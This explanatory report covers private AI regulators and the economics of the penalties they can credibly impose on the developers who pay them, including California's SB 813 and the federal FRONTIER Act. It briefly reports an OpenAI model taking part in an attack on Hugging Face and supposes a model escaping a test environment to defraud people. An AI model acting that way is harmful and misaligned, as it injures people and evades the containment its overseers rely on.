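# Private AI regulators and the penalties they can credibly impose on the developers who pay them

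## What a private AI regulator is and who pays it

A private AI regulator is a body outside government that sets or checks requirements for developers, the companies that build AI models, and can impose consequences on those that fail to meet them. The few developers that build the most capable models are called frontier developers. Several proposals would give private bodies a role in overseeing AI, and a California law has done so since 2026. In the best-known design, developers pay the regulator, which is awkward when it has to punish one of them.

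Suppose a regulator has three clients, all frontier developers, who each supply a third of its income. Its staff discover that one of them released a model without first testing whether it helps people make biological weapons, as the regulator's rules require. The staff can fine the developer or withdraw their approval, but the developer can respond by moving to a more lenient regulator and taking a third of the first regulator's income with it. If the staff accept an apology instead, the regulator keeps the fees. A penalty is credible only if the regulator would lose less by imposing it than by being lenient, and so would actually impose it. Much depends on the developer's exit cost, which is what it loses by leaving its regulator for a rival or for none.

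### Why governments look outside their own agencies

The main reason is that governments know less about frontier models than developers do. A government laboratory can test a car by buying one and crashing it, but it cannot examine a frontier model in the same way. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains that developers hold most of the knowledge about these models and protect it as a trade secret. Outsiders can send a model questions and grade the answers, but they cannot easily tell which filters shaped those answers or whether the developer changed the model after the test.

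Ball (2025), a policy researcher who has also worked in the White House science office, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that government agencies adopt new technology slowly and that Congress may underfund even work it supports. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips. Both parties have supported the controls, but the bureau lacks the money to enforce them properly and uses outdated computer systems. Ball also notes that fixed government salaries and slow hiring can keep experts away, but he does not consider hiring a problem unique to government, because the British and American AI safety institutes recruited able staff anyway.

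Governments could instead leave the technical rules to industry, and to a large extent they have. The European Union's AI Act, for example, relies on private standards bodies for much of its detail. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) object that many of these rules are not really technical, because how much risk the public should bear in return for faster innovation is a political choice, and standards committees do not answer to voters. They call this a democratic deficit and the government's lack of expertise a technical deficit, and their proposal is meant to remedy both.

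### The regulatory market

In a regulatory market, the government requires companies to buy oversight from competing private regulators that it licenses. The government first sets the outcomes it wants and leaves the methods open. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle. For example, Hadfield suggests that a model should not make a non-state group more likely to develop a biological weapon than it would be without AI.

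Private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, apply for licenses by showing that their methods achieve the government's goals. A government agency, the supervisor, licenses several in each field. Every developer must sign up with one, and in Hadfield's account a developer faces penalties if it has no licensed regulator or falls out of good standing with its regulator. The developer chooses its regulator and may switch. In theory it compares regulators only on cost and efficiency, because each had to prove that it meets the government's goals before getting a license.

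One company has no inherent right to fine another, so the regulators in this scheme get their authority from the contract that the developer signs and from the government's permission to fine developers that have signed or impose requirements on them. An earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), lists more powers for the regulators, including ordering audits and revoking a company's license to operate.

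The supervisor watches the regulators. It might check whether one regulator's clients account for too many road accidents, or hire people to attack systems a regulator has approved. If a regulator fails such a check, the supervisor can attach conditions to its license, suspend it or revoke it.

Hadfield and Clark use the example of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The government would announce a date by which frontier developers must have a contract to pay a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts would judge applicants for licenses on the broad principle that their testing should justify high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks cannot make the model useful for producing toxins as weapons. The panel would decide what "high confidence" means and revise its definition as methods improved. Hadfield and Clark expect today's nonprofit testing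 groups to compete for this work, either by raising far more philanthropic money or by becoming companies with investors.

Parts of the scheme already exist in other fields. Clark and Hadfield point to an international program for medical devices, in which manufacturers pay a private organization for one audit and five countries accept the result. By August 2018 the program had 14 auditing organizations, some still on probation, and 2,711 participating manufacturers. Government staff sit in on some audits to check the auditors. In England and Wales, a board set up under a 2007 law approves the bodies that regulate lawyers, and the lawyers pay those bodies' fees. There were nine such regulators when Clark and Hadfield wrote, but they competed little because each was tied to a professional title with its own long training. A solicitor, for example, could not simply move to the barristers' regulator.

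Hadfield and Clark have both had ties to companies that such a regulator would oversee. Hadfield was a senior policy advisor to OpenAI and Clark is a founder of Anthropic, according to the acknowledgments in the previous version of their article, also titled *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). Clark worked at OpenAI when they published the first version.

### What its authors warn about

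Hadfield and Clark describe several ways their market could fail. If only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, they write, it will be hard to sustain several competing regulators, each with more than one client and each at risk of losing some. A single regulator might also win most of the market, or the regulators might collude. Hadfield and Clark suggest antitrust law, caps on market share and rules that make switching regulators easier.

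Clark and Hadfield also worry about capture. A regulator that wants a developer's business may help the developer cheat on the government's goals, and the government may not notice. Their examples are the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of its certification work to aircraft makers' own employees and checked very little of it. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2015 government investigation, which found that one inspector responsible for almost 400 manufacturing staff had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year. They think an independent regulator would have had a weaker conflict of interest than Boeing's employees did. But the government would still have to supervise that regulator, which requires public money and a willingness to act.

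Hadfield accepts that a private regulator gains customers by being cheap and undemanding, but argues that the threat of losing its license limits how lenient it can be. Its market share "drops to zero" if the government finds that it has missed its goals or taken bribes. Rival regulators also have a reason to report one that cheats. She concludes that private regulators are probably no more likely than public agencies to be captured by the companies they regulate, and may be less likely.

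The government's threat to close a private regulator works best when several are licensed, because the closed regulator's clients can then move to another. Hadfield and Clark doubt that several can exist where there are very few developers. Clark and Hadfield saw a related problem with the rating agencies: so many financial rules relied on their ratings that nobody believed the government would withdraw its approval.

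The proposal also needs institutions that barely exist yet. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* summarizes an April 2024 workshop of 33 experts, who concluded that governments would need clearer goals and more technical staff, that someone would have to build licensing and insurance systems, and that pilot projects should come first.

### Ball's opt-in version

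Ball names Hadfield and Clark's article as one of his largest sources of inspiration, but his plan doesn't require developers to use a private regulator. A government commission licenses private regulators, and a developer may ask one of them for a certificate. The regulator publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year. If someone else misuses a certified developer's model, the victims can't sue the developer under tort law, the body of law that lets injured people claim compensation.

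The protection does not cover a developer that acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It also does not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so if a model escaped from a company's test environment and began defrauding people, the victims could still sue. Ball also sketches weaker versions, in which full protection might stop at, for example, $500 million of property damage. Above that, a court would only presume that the developer took reasonable care, and the victim could try to prove otherwise (a "rebuttable presumption").

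A developer can lose the protection in two ways. Its regulator can withdraw it if the developer breaks the standards. The commission can also revoke the regulator's license for negligence, such as ignoring violations, in which case all the regulator's clients lose protection at once. Ball imagines two companies, A and B, that have both chosen the most lenient regulator available. B's model causes a major harm, the commission closes the regulator, and A loses its protection too. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and intends it to be one, so that developers avoid lax regulators and the commission uses the power only for serious misconduct.

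A developer that leaves Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market altogether breaks the law, while one that leaves Ball's plan faces ordinary lawsuits again. Those lawsuits may or may not be expensive, depending on what courts decide about AI.

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for a closely related model, the independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO is a private body, licensed or designated by government, that assesses the risks of AI models or a developer's safety measures. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described IVOs as "super-auditors" that can judge whether a model exceeds minimum legal requirements. Fathom sponsored the California bill, SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes as a voluntary framework. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that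 speakers at a February 2026 workshop said industry demand for independent checks was still too weak, and that this made venture capitalists hesitant.

### Where a regulator's money can come from

The simplest source of funding is a client-pays fee, where the company under review chooses its reviewer and pays it. Hadfield and Clark's red-teaming contracts work this way. The two parties settle the price and any renewal between themselves.

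A pooled levy is a compulsory charge on a whole industry. Companies pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and the fund pays for the regulator. No company pays its reviewer directly, and a company that dislikes a decision cannot stop paying unless it leaves the industry.

A regulator may also get part of its income from retained fines, which are penalties it keeps. The law may let a regulator collect fines but require it to pass the money on to the treasury or to victims.

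Outside money comes from people or institutions that the regulator does not oversee, such as philanthropists, taxpayers or investors. Ball thinks philanthropy alone could cover much of the cost of a private AI regulator. Fathom, which promotes IVOs but is not one, relies on philanthropic gifts and refuses donations from corporations, including AI companies.

A regulator can draw on more than one of these sources. Hadfield imagines nonprofit regulators that combine fees with donations, as hospitals and universities do, and for-profit ones that start on venture capital. Support can also come in kind. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated an incident in which an OpenAI model took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. For the investigation, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free, according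 to the news article *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

### Who can punish a developer

The private regulator itself may have the power to fine a developer under their contract, demand changes to a model or withdraw a certificate. Some private regulators can also shut a company out of its trade. For example, FINRA, which regulates US securities brokers, can expel a firm. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), an industry-funded body that enforces rules on its members under the oversight of a government agency.

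The supervisor has the public power to penalize a developer that has no regulator where the law requires one. It can also act against the regulator's license, which would indirectly affect developers such as companies A and B.

Courts can order a developer to compensate the people it has harmed, with or without a private regulator. A law can also let a private regulator's certificate block such a claim or make it harder to win. Hadfield and Freedman (who runs Fathom) argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that any system of oversight needs liability law to be effective, and that without it a private reviewer's findings have no consequences.

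An insurer that covers a developer against such claims can raise its premium, narrow the cover or refuse to renew it. It can also reward good conduct with lower premiums, which Hadfield and Freedman expect insurers to offer developers that pass an independent check. They add that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable for what.

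## When a regulator paid by developers can afford to punish one

A private regulator may have the power to punish a developer and still never use it. For a penalty to work, it must be large enough to deter the developer from breaking the rule, but small enough that the developer would rather accept it than leave the regulator. It must also be credible, which means the regulator must lose less by imposing it than by being lenient.

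### Deterring the developer and collecting the penalty

Economists usually assume that people break a rule when they gain more than they expect to pay in penalties. Polinsky (1979), in *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, defines the expected fine as the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $30 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model a few weeks early. If its regulator detects three in ten such violations, the penalty has to cost the developer more than $100 million to deter it.

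A government could get the same deterrence for less money by doubling the fine and catching half as many violators. Following a 1968 argument by the economist Gary Becker, Polinsky shows that a government should therefore set the fine as high as violators can pay. A private regulator has to set a lower maximum, because a developer will not pay more than its exit cost, which is what it would lose by moving to another regulator. A developer with an exit cost of $60 million will leave rather than accept a $100 million penalty. The regulator could ask for slightly less than $60 million, but then it would have to detect more than half of all violations to deter any, which takes more inspectors and better access to the developer's models.

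How much a developer loses by leaving its regulator depends mainly on the law and on the alternatives. If the law requires developers to have a licensed regulator, a developer can leave only by switching to another one, and it gains little if that one is just as strict. Customers can increase the loss by avoiding developers that choose a lax regulator. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) reports that in earlier game-theory models, regulation was effective and development safe only when users based their trust in developers on how effective the regulators were.

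### What the regulator stands to lose

A regulator that cares only about money will punish a developer if

*expected lost fees + cost of enforcement < fines kept + expected loss from discovered leniency*

The expected lost fees are the value of the developer's future business multiplied by how much the penalty raises the chance that the developer leaves. Enforcement costs include investigators and lawyers. The expected loss from leniency is what the supervisor would take away from the regulator, multiplied by the chance that the supervisor finds out and acts.

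Suppose again that a regulator has three developers as clients, and that each one's business is worth $40 million to the regulator (the numbers here are invented). A penalty raises the punished developer's chance of leaving by 50 percentage points, so punishing costs the regulator $20 million on average. If the supervisor discovers that the regulator let a developer off, it revokes the regulator's license, and the regulator loses all $120 million. Leaving aside enforcement costs and fines, punishing pays if the chance of discovery is more than one in six, because a sixth of $120 million is $20 million.

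Suppose the regulator has only one client. Punishing it still costs $20 million on average, but the license is now worth just $40 million, so punishing pays only if the chance of discovery is more than one in two. The other two developers' fees made the regulator stricter because they gave it more to lose. In general, the chance of discovery must exceed the increase in the developer's chance of leaving multiplied by the developer's share of the regulator's income. For a client that supplies a tenth of the income, that threshold would be one in twenty.

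This benefit of having several clients depends on the others staying. The other clients may take the penalty as a sign of how the regulator will treat them and look for a more lenient one. If punishing one developer makes all three 50 percentage points more likely to leave, the regulator expects to lose $60 million in fees, and the threshold returns to one in two. Frontier developers would probably notice a penalty against one of them, since there are few of them and they do similar work under the same rules.

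Enforcement costs make things worse by raising the threshold. With three clients, it rises from one in six to one in five if the investigation and legal dispute cost $4 million.

The supervisor also has to act on what it discovers. If it detects half of all lenient decisions but revokes the license in only a quarter of those cases, the regulator's chance of losing its license for a lenient decision is one in eight. That is below one in six, so the regulator gains from leniency even with three clients. Hadfield and Clark expect supervision to be easier than regulating companies directly, because a government might watch 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This advantage would be much smaller for frontier AI, because there are so few developers.

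Real regulators care about more than money. Staff may punish a developer because they think it is right, or because letting one violation pass would encourage others. But a regulator can also depend on developers for things other than fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes this problem among the organizations that test frontier models today. Developers take part voluntarily and have a lot of influence over the terms. An assessor that wants access to the next model needs to keep the developer's goodwill, so it may avoid or soften critical findings. This applies even to a nonprofit that takes no money from developers, because it can still lose access.

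### Which penalties cost the regulator least

A regulator can choose among penalties, some of which put much less of the regulator's income at risk than others. The table ranks them roughly from least to most income at risk.

| Penalty | What it costs the regulator |
|---|---|
| Extra testing at the developer's expense | Very little, and it may earn fees by running the tests itself |
| Closer monitoring | Staff time and some goodwill |
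| Publishing the violation | Cooperation and perhaps access, if the publicity hurts the developer |
| Referring the case to government | Trust, as other developers may share less with the regulator |
| Fine | A possible legal dispute and a higher chance of departure, minus any money it keeps |
| Delaying a release | A still higher chance of departure, because a delay can cost a developer its lead over competitors |
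| Suspending a certificate | Possibly fees during the suspension, and the developer has a strong reason to find another regulator |
| Expulsion | All of the developer's business, with certainty |

The order can change from case to case. For example, publishing evidence of a serious safety failure could harm a developer more than a small fine would, and make it more likely to leave.

Suppose that extra testing, at one end of the table, raises the developer's chance of leaving by only 5 percentage points. The regulator then expects to lose $2 million by ordering the tests. It should order them if its chance of losing its license for leniency is above one in sixty with three clients, or one in twenty with one. Expulsion, at the other end, costs the regulator the full $40 million. With three clients, the threshold is one in three. With one client, the regulator would only break even if it were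 certain to lose its license for leniency, so its threat to expel that client is not credible.

Penalties that cost the regulator little may also cost the developer little. Extra tests that cost a developer $5 million will not deter a violation worth $30 million, even if the regulator detects every one. Corrective work can cost more. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of machine unlearning, in which a company removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. A company that fails the audit pays a fine and must also do the unlearning properly, which can make its model perform worse. A private regulator could similarly order a developer to retrain a model or add safeguards. The developer might lose far more than the regulator spends on checking the work, although a very expensive order could also make the developer leave.

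### Graded enforcement

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should begin with mild measures and escalate only if a company doesn't cooperate. They drew the measures as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator tries to persuade the company. If that fails, it sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the company's license. The regulator moves back down when the company starts to comply.

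Ayres and Braithwaite thought that many companies would comply if asked, and that punishing them immediately would waste money and create resentment. But persuasion works better when the company knows that the regulator can go further. They also warned against giving a regulator a drastic penalty as its only one, because using it for a small violation would seem so excessive that companies would expect the regulator never to use it.

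Graded enforcement suits a regulator that depends on fees, because it can settle most cases with the penalties that cost it the least revenue. But each penalty depends on the threat of a harsher one. If a developer knows that its regulator will never expel it, it has less reason to accept a suspension. If it can ignore a suspension, it has less reason to delay a release when the regulator asks, and so on down to the warning. A court might enforce some of these penalties as terms of a contract, but the regulator would have to sue its own client.

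One solution is to have a body that doesn't depend on the developer's fees impose the most severe penalties. The private regulator could order tests and publish findings itself, then ask a government agency to act against a developer that still refuses to comply. But if the agency lacks the staff to take up cases, or is reluctant to stop a leading developer from releasing a model, the developer can still ignore the regulator's warnings.

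Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to bring cases themselves. If a private AI regulator were lenient, this would make it more likely that someone found out. Developers would probably object to sharing trade secrets with these groups.

### Self-regulation under the threat of government enforcement

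*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models how much a government threat can influence a self-regulatory organization (SRO) that investigates its members for fraud and wants them to earn as much as possible. Competing private regulators differ somewhat from an SRO, but a regulator that fears losing developers also has a reason to look after their interests.

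In the model, a customer hires a member of the SRO, such as a broker, to make an investment, and only the broker knows how well it does. If it returns $200, the broker can report $20 and keep the other $180. The customer can discourage this by relying on the SRO to investigate and punish fraud, or by promising the broker a large share of any good result. The less often the SRO investigates, the weaker the threat of punishment and the larger the share the customer has to offer. Brokers therefore earn more when their own regulator is lax, even though they compete with each other for customers.

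This has a limit, because some customers will take their money elsewhere if brokers become too expensive. The SRO picks the level of enforcement that earns its members the most, which is laxer than customers would like. *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (2000), an earlier version of the paper, found that penalties are also lower than customers would choose. If brokers don't mind risk, control over enforcement lets them earn as much as a monopoly would. The SRO becomes stricter when customers have better alternatives to its members.

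DeMarzo and colleagues then add a government that cares about customers. The government sees how often the SRO investigates and can add its own investigations, but these cost more because it knows less about the industry. Customers end up paying for them, so some stop using brokers, which hurts the SRO's members. The SRO avoids this by investigating just often enough that the government has no reason to step in. In equilibrium the government never investigates, but the threat that it could still leaves customers better off.

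Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, tested this in a laboratory in Prague with 168 participants. Half played self-regulatory organizations (SROs) and half played governments, while the researchers calculated what customers and brokers would do. In the main version, the SRO moved first and chose whether to investigate none, 32% or 67% of the brokers who reported a bad result. The government then chose from the same options, but each investigation cost it four times as much.

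An SRO that chose the low rate would earn 17 points if the government did nothing. But the government would add a low rate of its own, because that would earn it 9 points instead of 7, and the SRO's payoff would fall to 10. If the SRO chose the high rate, the government would do best by staying out, and the SRO would earn 11. An SRO that anticipates these responses therefore chooses the high rate, but gains only one point by doing so.

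At first, fewer than half of the pairs made the choices the theory predicts. By the last few rounds 50% to 60% did, whereas 11% would have if they had chosen at random. Van Koten and Ortmann consider the predictions confirmed. The support is much stronger for the government's side. In the last two rounds, over 90% of the government players chose the best response to what the SRO had done. The SRO players had to anticipate that response, and they made more mistakes.

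For AI, the main difficulty is that the self-regulatory organization (SRO) is only as strict as the government would be on its own. Van Koten and Ortmann calculated payoffs for a government whose investigations cost 5.5 times as much as the SRO's, and the investigation rate that government would choose on its own fell from 67% to 54%. The SRO could then investigate less and still keep the government from stepping in. Governments have limited knowledge of frontier models, so their own investigations would also be expensive and their threat to step in would be less effective.

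A self-regulatory organization's investigations can also displace the penalties that customers impose through reputation, and leave those customers worse off, as DeMarzo and colleagues show in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007). A company that buys AI models might similarly look less closely at a developer's safety record if the developer has a certificate from a private regulator.

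### Paying regulators to detect violations

A government can also reward private regulators for doing their job well. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways of doing so in a model of Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market. In the model, the government cannot directly tell a careful regulator from a careless one.

The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. The companies race to build a valuable AI system, and those that skip safety work move 1.5 times as fast but have a 60% risk of disaster. A careful regulator spends one unit more than a careless one and, in the main example, detects 60% of these unsafe companies, while a careless regulator detects none. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one. Each company sees how careful its regulator is before acting, so one option is to be safe only when the regulator is careful.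 Over time, regulators and companies tend to copy their highest-earning peers.

Under what Bova and colleagues call bounty incentives, the government pays a regulator 1.2 units when it catches an unsafe company. Paying only for results seems efficient, but in the simulations companies ended up behaving as they would have with no regulators. When companies behave safely around careful regulators, a careful regulator catches nobody and loses the one unit it spent, while a careless regulator loses nothing. Regulators therefore learn not to spend money on being careful, and companies go back to being unsafe.

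Under vigilant incentives, the government pays every regulator 1.2 units but takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed an unsafe company. Faced with the same companies, a careful regulator now earns 0.2 units and a careless one earns nothing. The payment only has to be larger than the extra cost of being careful. In the simulations, many regulators invested, and many but not all companies became safe. When every company was safe for a while, some regulators became complacent, and unsafe companies could return. Careful regulators lost money and gave up when companies were unsafe regardless of what regulators did.

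A bounty resembles a fine that the regulator keeps, while a vigilant payment gives the regulator something to lose if the government discovers the regulator's mistakes. On this model, a government that wants strict regulators should threaten them with a loss for being lenient rather than rely on rewarding them for punishing developers.

Bova and colleagues also consider how severe punishment should be. A regulator that detects most violations can deter companies with mild penalties, but one that misses many needs harsher ones. They regard a complete ban on a company as mostly unrealistic, because large companies are hard to remove from markets they dominate. Their example is Microsoft, which faced legal action for anticompetitive behavior but stayed in the same markets.

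Bova and colleagues compare the private market with a government regulator that detects violations equally well. The government regulator deters all unsafe behavior when society would want companies to be safe. But it also punishes companies when society would benefit from letting them take risks and move faster, so they prefer the private market overall. They add that overregulation stops being an important concern once AI can do enough harm to people outside the companies that build it.

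The model leaves out the problem of client fees, however, because companies in it cannot punish a strict regulator by taking their business elsewhere. Bova and colleagues expect that in a real market AI companies would pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favorably, so the government might have to pay well over one unit to offset those fees. The government also needs to find unsafe companies that the regulators missed, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to get from them. And regulators might be reluctant to join a market in which one missed violation could ruin them.

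The number of developers also matters. In the published version of the article, Bova (2024) reports that the results did not change with around 10 auditors instead of 50, but that the payments helped less with around 10 AI companies. Frontier AI development may be concentrated in even fewer companies.

### Regulators that live on fines

A regulator that keeps the fines it collects has less reason to fear losing a client. In the example with three developers, keeping a $20 million fine would cover the expected loss of fees, and the regulator would punish the developer even if nobody was watching. If it kept $30 million, it would make an average profit of $10 million per penalty, whether or not the developer had done anything wrong.

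*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposes a system of this kind for law enforcement in general. Private firms would investigate offenses, take offenders to court and keep the whole fine. A firm that lost its case would pay the defendant's legal expenses. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) notes that England had a similar system for centuries, with fines split between the Crown and whoever brought the offender to justice. England gradually abandoned the practice in the nineteenth century.

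Landes and Posner argue that private enforcers who keep the fines they collect will enforce the law too much. Suppose an offense causes $1 million of harm. If the authorities caught every offender, the right fine would be $1 million. It is cheaper to catch one offender in ten and fine them $10 million, since the expected fine is still $1 million. A government can set the high fine and keep its police force small. But a private firm that earns $10 million per conviction will keep hiring investigators as long as the reward covers their cost. It will catch more than one offender in ten, so society will spend more on enforcement than it needs to and deter too much.

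Polinsky reaches the opposite conclusion for very harmful offenses. A private enforcer has to collect enough in fines to cover its costs, but people who obey the law pay no fines. For these offenses, the government should be willing to lose money to deter nearly everyone. A private firm cannot afford that loss, even if its costs are lower than the government's. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* adds that enforcers may monitor less because they expect strong deterrence to reduce their revenue. Bova and colleagues' bounties fail for much the same reason.

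Both problems could arise in AI. A regulator funded by fines might pursue developers for minor reporting errors, which are common and easy to prove. It would earn very little from preventing a rare violation that could cause a catastrophe, and Polinsky's argument applies most strongly to such violations. Bova and colleagues add that a regulator paid by bounty could invent or exaggerate violations, particularly when companies are behaving well and real ones are rare. Developers would then have less reason to follow the rules, since compliance would not protect them from punishment.

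Letting a regulator keep the fines it collects also affects which penalties it chooses. Lemos and Minzner (2014) argue that public agencies with a financial stake in enforcement bring more cases and seek money rather than court orders that would change the offender's behavior. The incentive is strongest when an agency keeps the money, but it can exist even when everything goes to the treasury, because officials like to point to the sums they have recovered. An AI regulator with this incentive might fine a developer for an unsafe model when delaying the release would be better.

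The supervisor could let a regulator keep only part of each fine, or pay it a separate amount for each violation it detects. Polinsky finds that adjusting the payment can produce the best outcome if private enforcement is cheaper than public enforcement and several enforcers compete. This generally doesn't work with a single private enforcer, because no payment may be enough to make a monopolist enforce as much as society would want. An AI regulator could easily be the only enforcer if there are too few frontier developers to support a second one.

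## Verification organizations in California's law and the federal FRONTIER bill

California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, creates an official designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs) but does not require developers to hire one. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed IVO, which would report on them to the government. Neither measure lets an IVO fine a developer, and under both, the developer chooses and pays its IVO.

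### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill similar to Ball's opt-in plan. A developer that met the standards of a private organization accredited by the state attorney general would have gained protection from tort lawsuits. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an Institute for Law and AI essay in AI Frontiers, describes this version and says that the bill failed. The liability shield failed, but the legislature later passed an amended bill without it. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill and reproduces its final text, the state senate accepted the last amendments 37–0 on August 30, 2026, and the governor signed the act on September 9.

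Under California's act, an IVO is an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency recognizes as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. Another version of the bill would have created a new commission to designate IVOs, but the final act gives this work to the existing agency. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how organizations apply, what they have to show and when it will suspend or end a designation, so California may have no designated IVOs before then. A companion measure, AB 1405, covers AI auditors more generally.

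An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the fee may not depend on what it finds. This rule prevents bonuses for favorable reports, but a developer can still drop an IVO after an unfavorable one. Suppose an IVO charges a developer $2 million a year and hopes to keep the contract for five years. If it reports a serious problem in the first year, it still receives that year's $2 million, but the developer may then hire someone else, costing the IVO the other $8 million.

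The act also requires the agency to consider whether an IVO is independent of the companies it assesses and has no "operational or management dependence" on them. The act doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one client, though the agency could add a limit when it writes its criteria. The agency may also struggle to determine what a market rate is while there are only a few IVOs and a few developers that want their services.

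### What a developer in California can lose

An IVO in California cannot stop a client from releasing a model. Its most severe option is to write a critical report, which the act does not require anyone to publish or send to the state. Each IVO reports to the agency and the legislature once a year, but only on its own methods, governance and funding, and on changes to the information in its application. A developer that dislikes a report can end the contract, with or without hiring another IVO.

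The report may matter more in court. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI model, the fact that the developer was audited under a standard the agency identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A good audit may help the developer argue that it took reasonable care, but the judge or jury can still find against it.

The size of the penalty an IVO can impose depends on how much this help is worth to the developer. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer expects to pay $200 million in damages over the next few years. An IVO that could withdraw a complete shield against those damages could impose a $200 million penalty. If an audit reduces the expected damages by only a tenth, the penalty is $20 million. A developer that expects few lawsuits, or expects to win them anyway, would lose even less by doing without an IVO.

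An audit can hurt the developer that paid for it. If the auditor finds a danger and the developer releases the model anyway, people harmed by the model may use the report to show that the developer knew about the danger. A cautious developer may decide it is safer to have no report, or to choose a verification organization that is unlikely to write a damaging one.

The final act leaves the IVO with a weaker penalty, but by dropping the shield, the legislature preserved the courts' penalties. Under the 2025 version, a lenient IVO could have certified an unsafe developer and left the people the developer harmed unable to sue.

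Customers could give an IVO's report more weight. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the nonprofit Fathom, describes a system that companies join voluntarily to earn "a trusted signal" and legal clarity. If hospitals or banks refused to buy models without an IVO's approval, a developer would lose sales by leaving the system. The act doesn't require customers to insist on approval, and the speakers at Fathom's workshop saw little industry demand.

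The agency has similarly limited power to deter IVOs from being lenient. It can consider ending an IVO's designation if the IVO fails to follow appropriate standards, misrepresents something in an audit report, has a conflict of interest or behaves in a way that casts doubt on its integrity. But the agency doesn't routinely receive the audit reports, so it would often have to learn about leniency from a complaint or a news story. And if few developers want a designated IVO, an organization would lose little business by giving up its designation.

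Connecticut and Virginia have moved in a similar direction. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in spring 2026 that includes a multi-year pilot program. The AI Frontiers essay explains that the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and that their certification gives a company some help in court but not complete protection. Virginia has so far only told a state commission to study the idea.

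### Who must hire an IVO under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with four other sponsors from both parties, and shows that it went to two House committees that day. One of those sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. The sponsors are still changing the July text. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

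Jay Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER bill as a way to concentrate oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places more duties on larger developers. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years must publish a safety framework explaining how it will identify and reduce catastrophic risks. It must also hire an auditor every year to check whether it followed the framework.

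Only a "very large frontier developer" must also hire an IVO. To qualify, a company and its affiliates need more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The revenue can come from any source, including advertising or online shopping.

The yearly auditor checks whether a developer kept its promises, while the IVO judges whether those promises are good enough. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom's staff writes that laws requiring developers only to publish their safety plans leave them "grading their own homework", and likens the IVO's work to an independent crash test. The op-ed was describing an earlier draft of the bill, and its comparison slightly overstates what the July text requires. An IVO must assess a developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards, but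 the bill leaves the amount of model testing to the IVO's own plan and to later regulations.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs and would have 180 days to write the licensing rules (Lori Trahan's office, 2026). An applicant would submit a plan with its methods and staff qualifications, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, for example in biological weapons, but would remain responsible for their work.

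Developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If the rules took the full 180 days, the deadline would fall about a year and a half or more after the bill became law. It would apply even if only one IVO existed. Developers could not then switch to a rival, which would help the IVO to be strict. But revoking the only IVO's license would leave every developer unable to obey the law, so the Under Secretary could hardly do it.

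### Reports that go to the government and the developer at once

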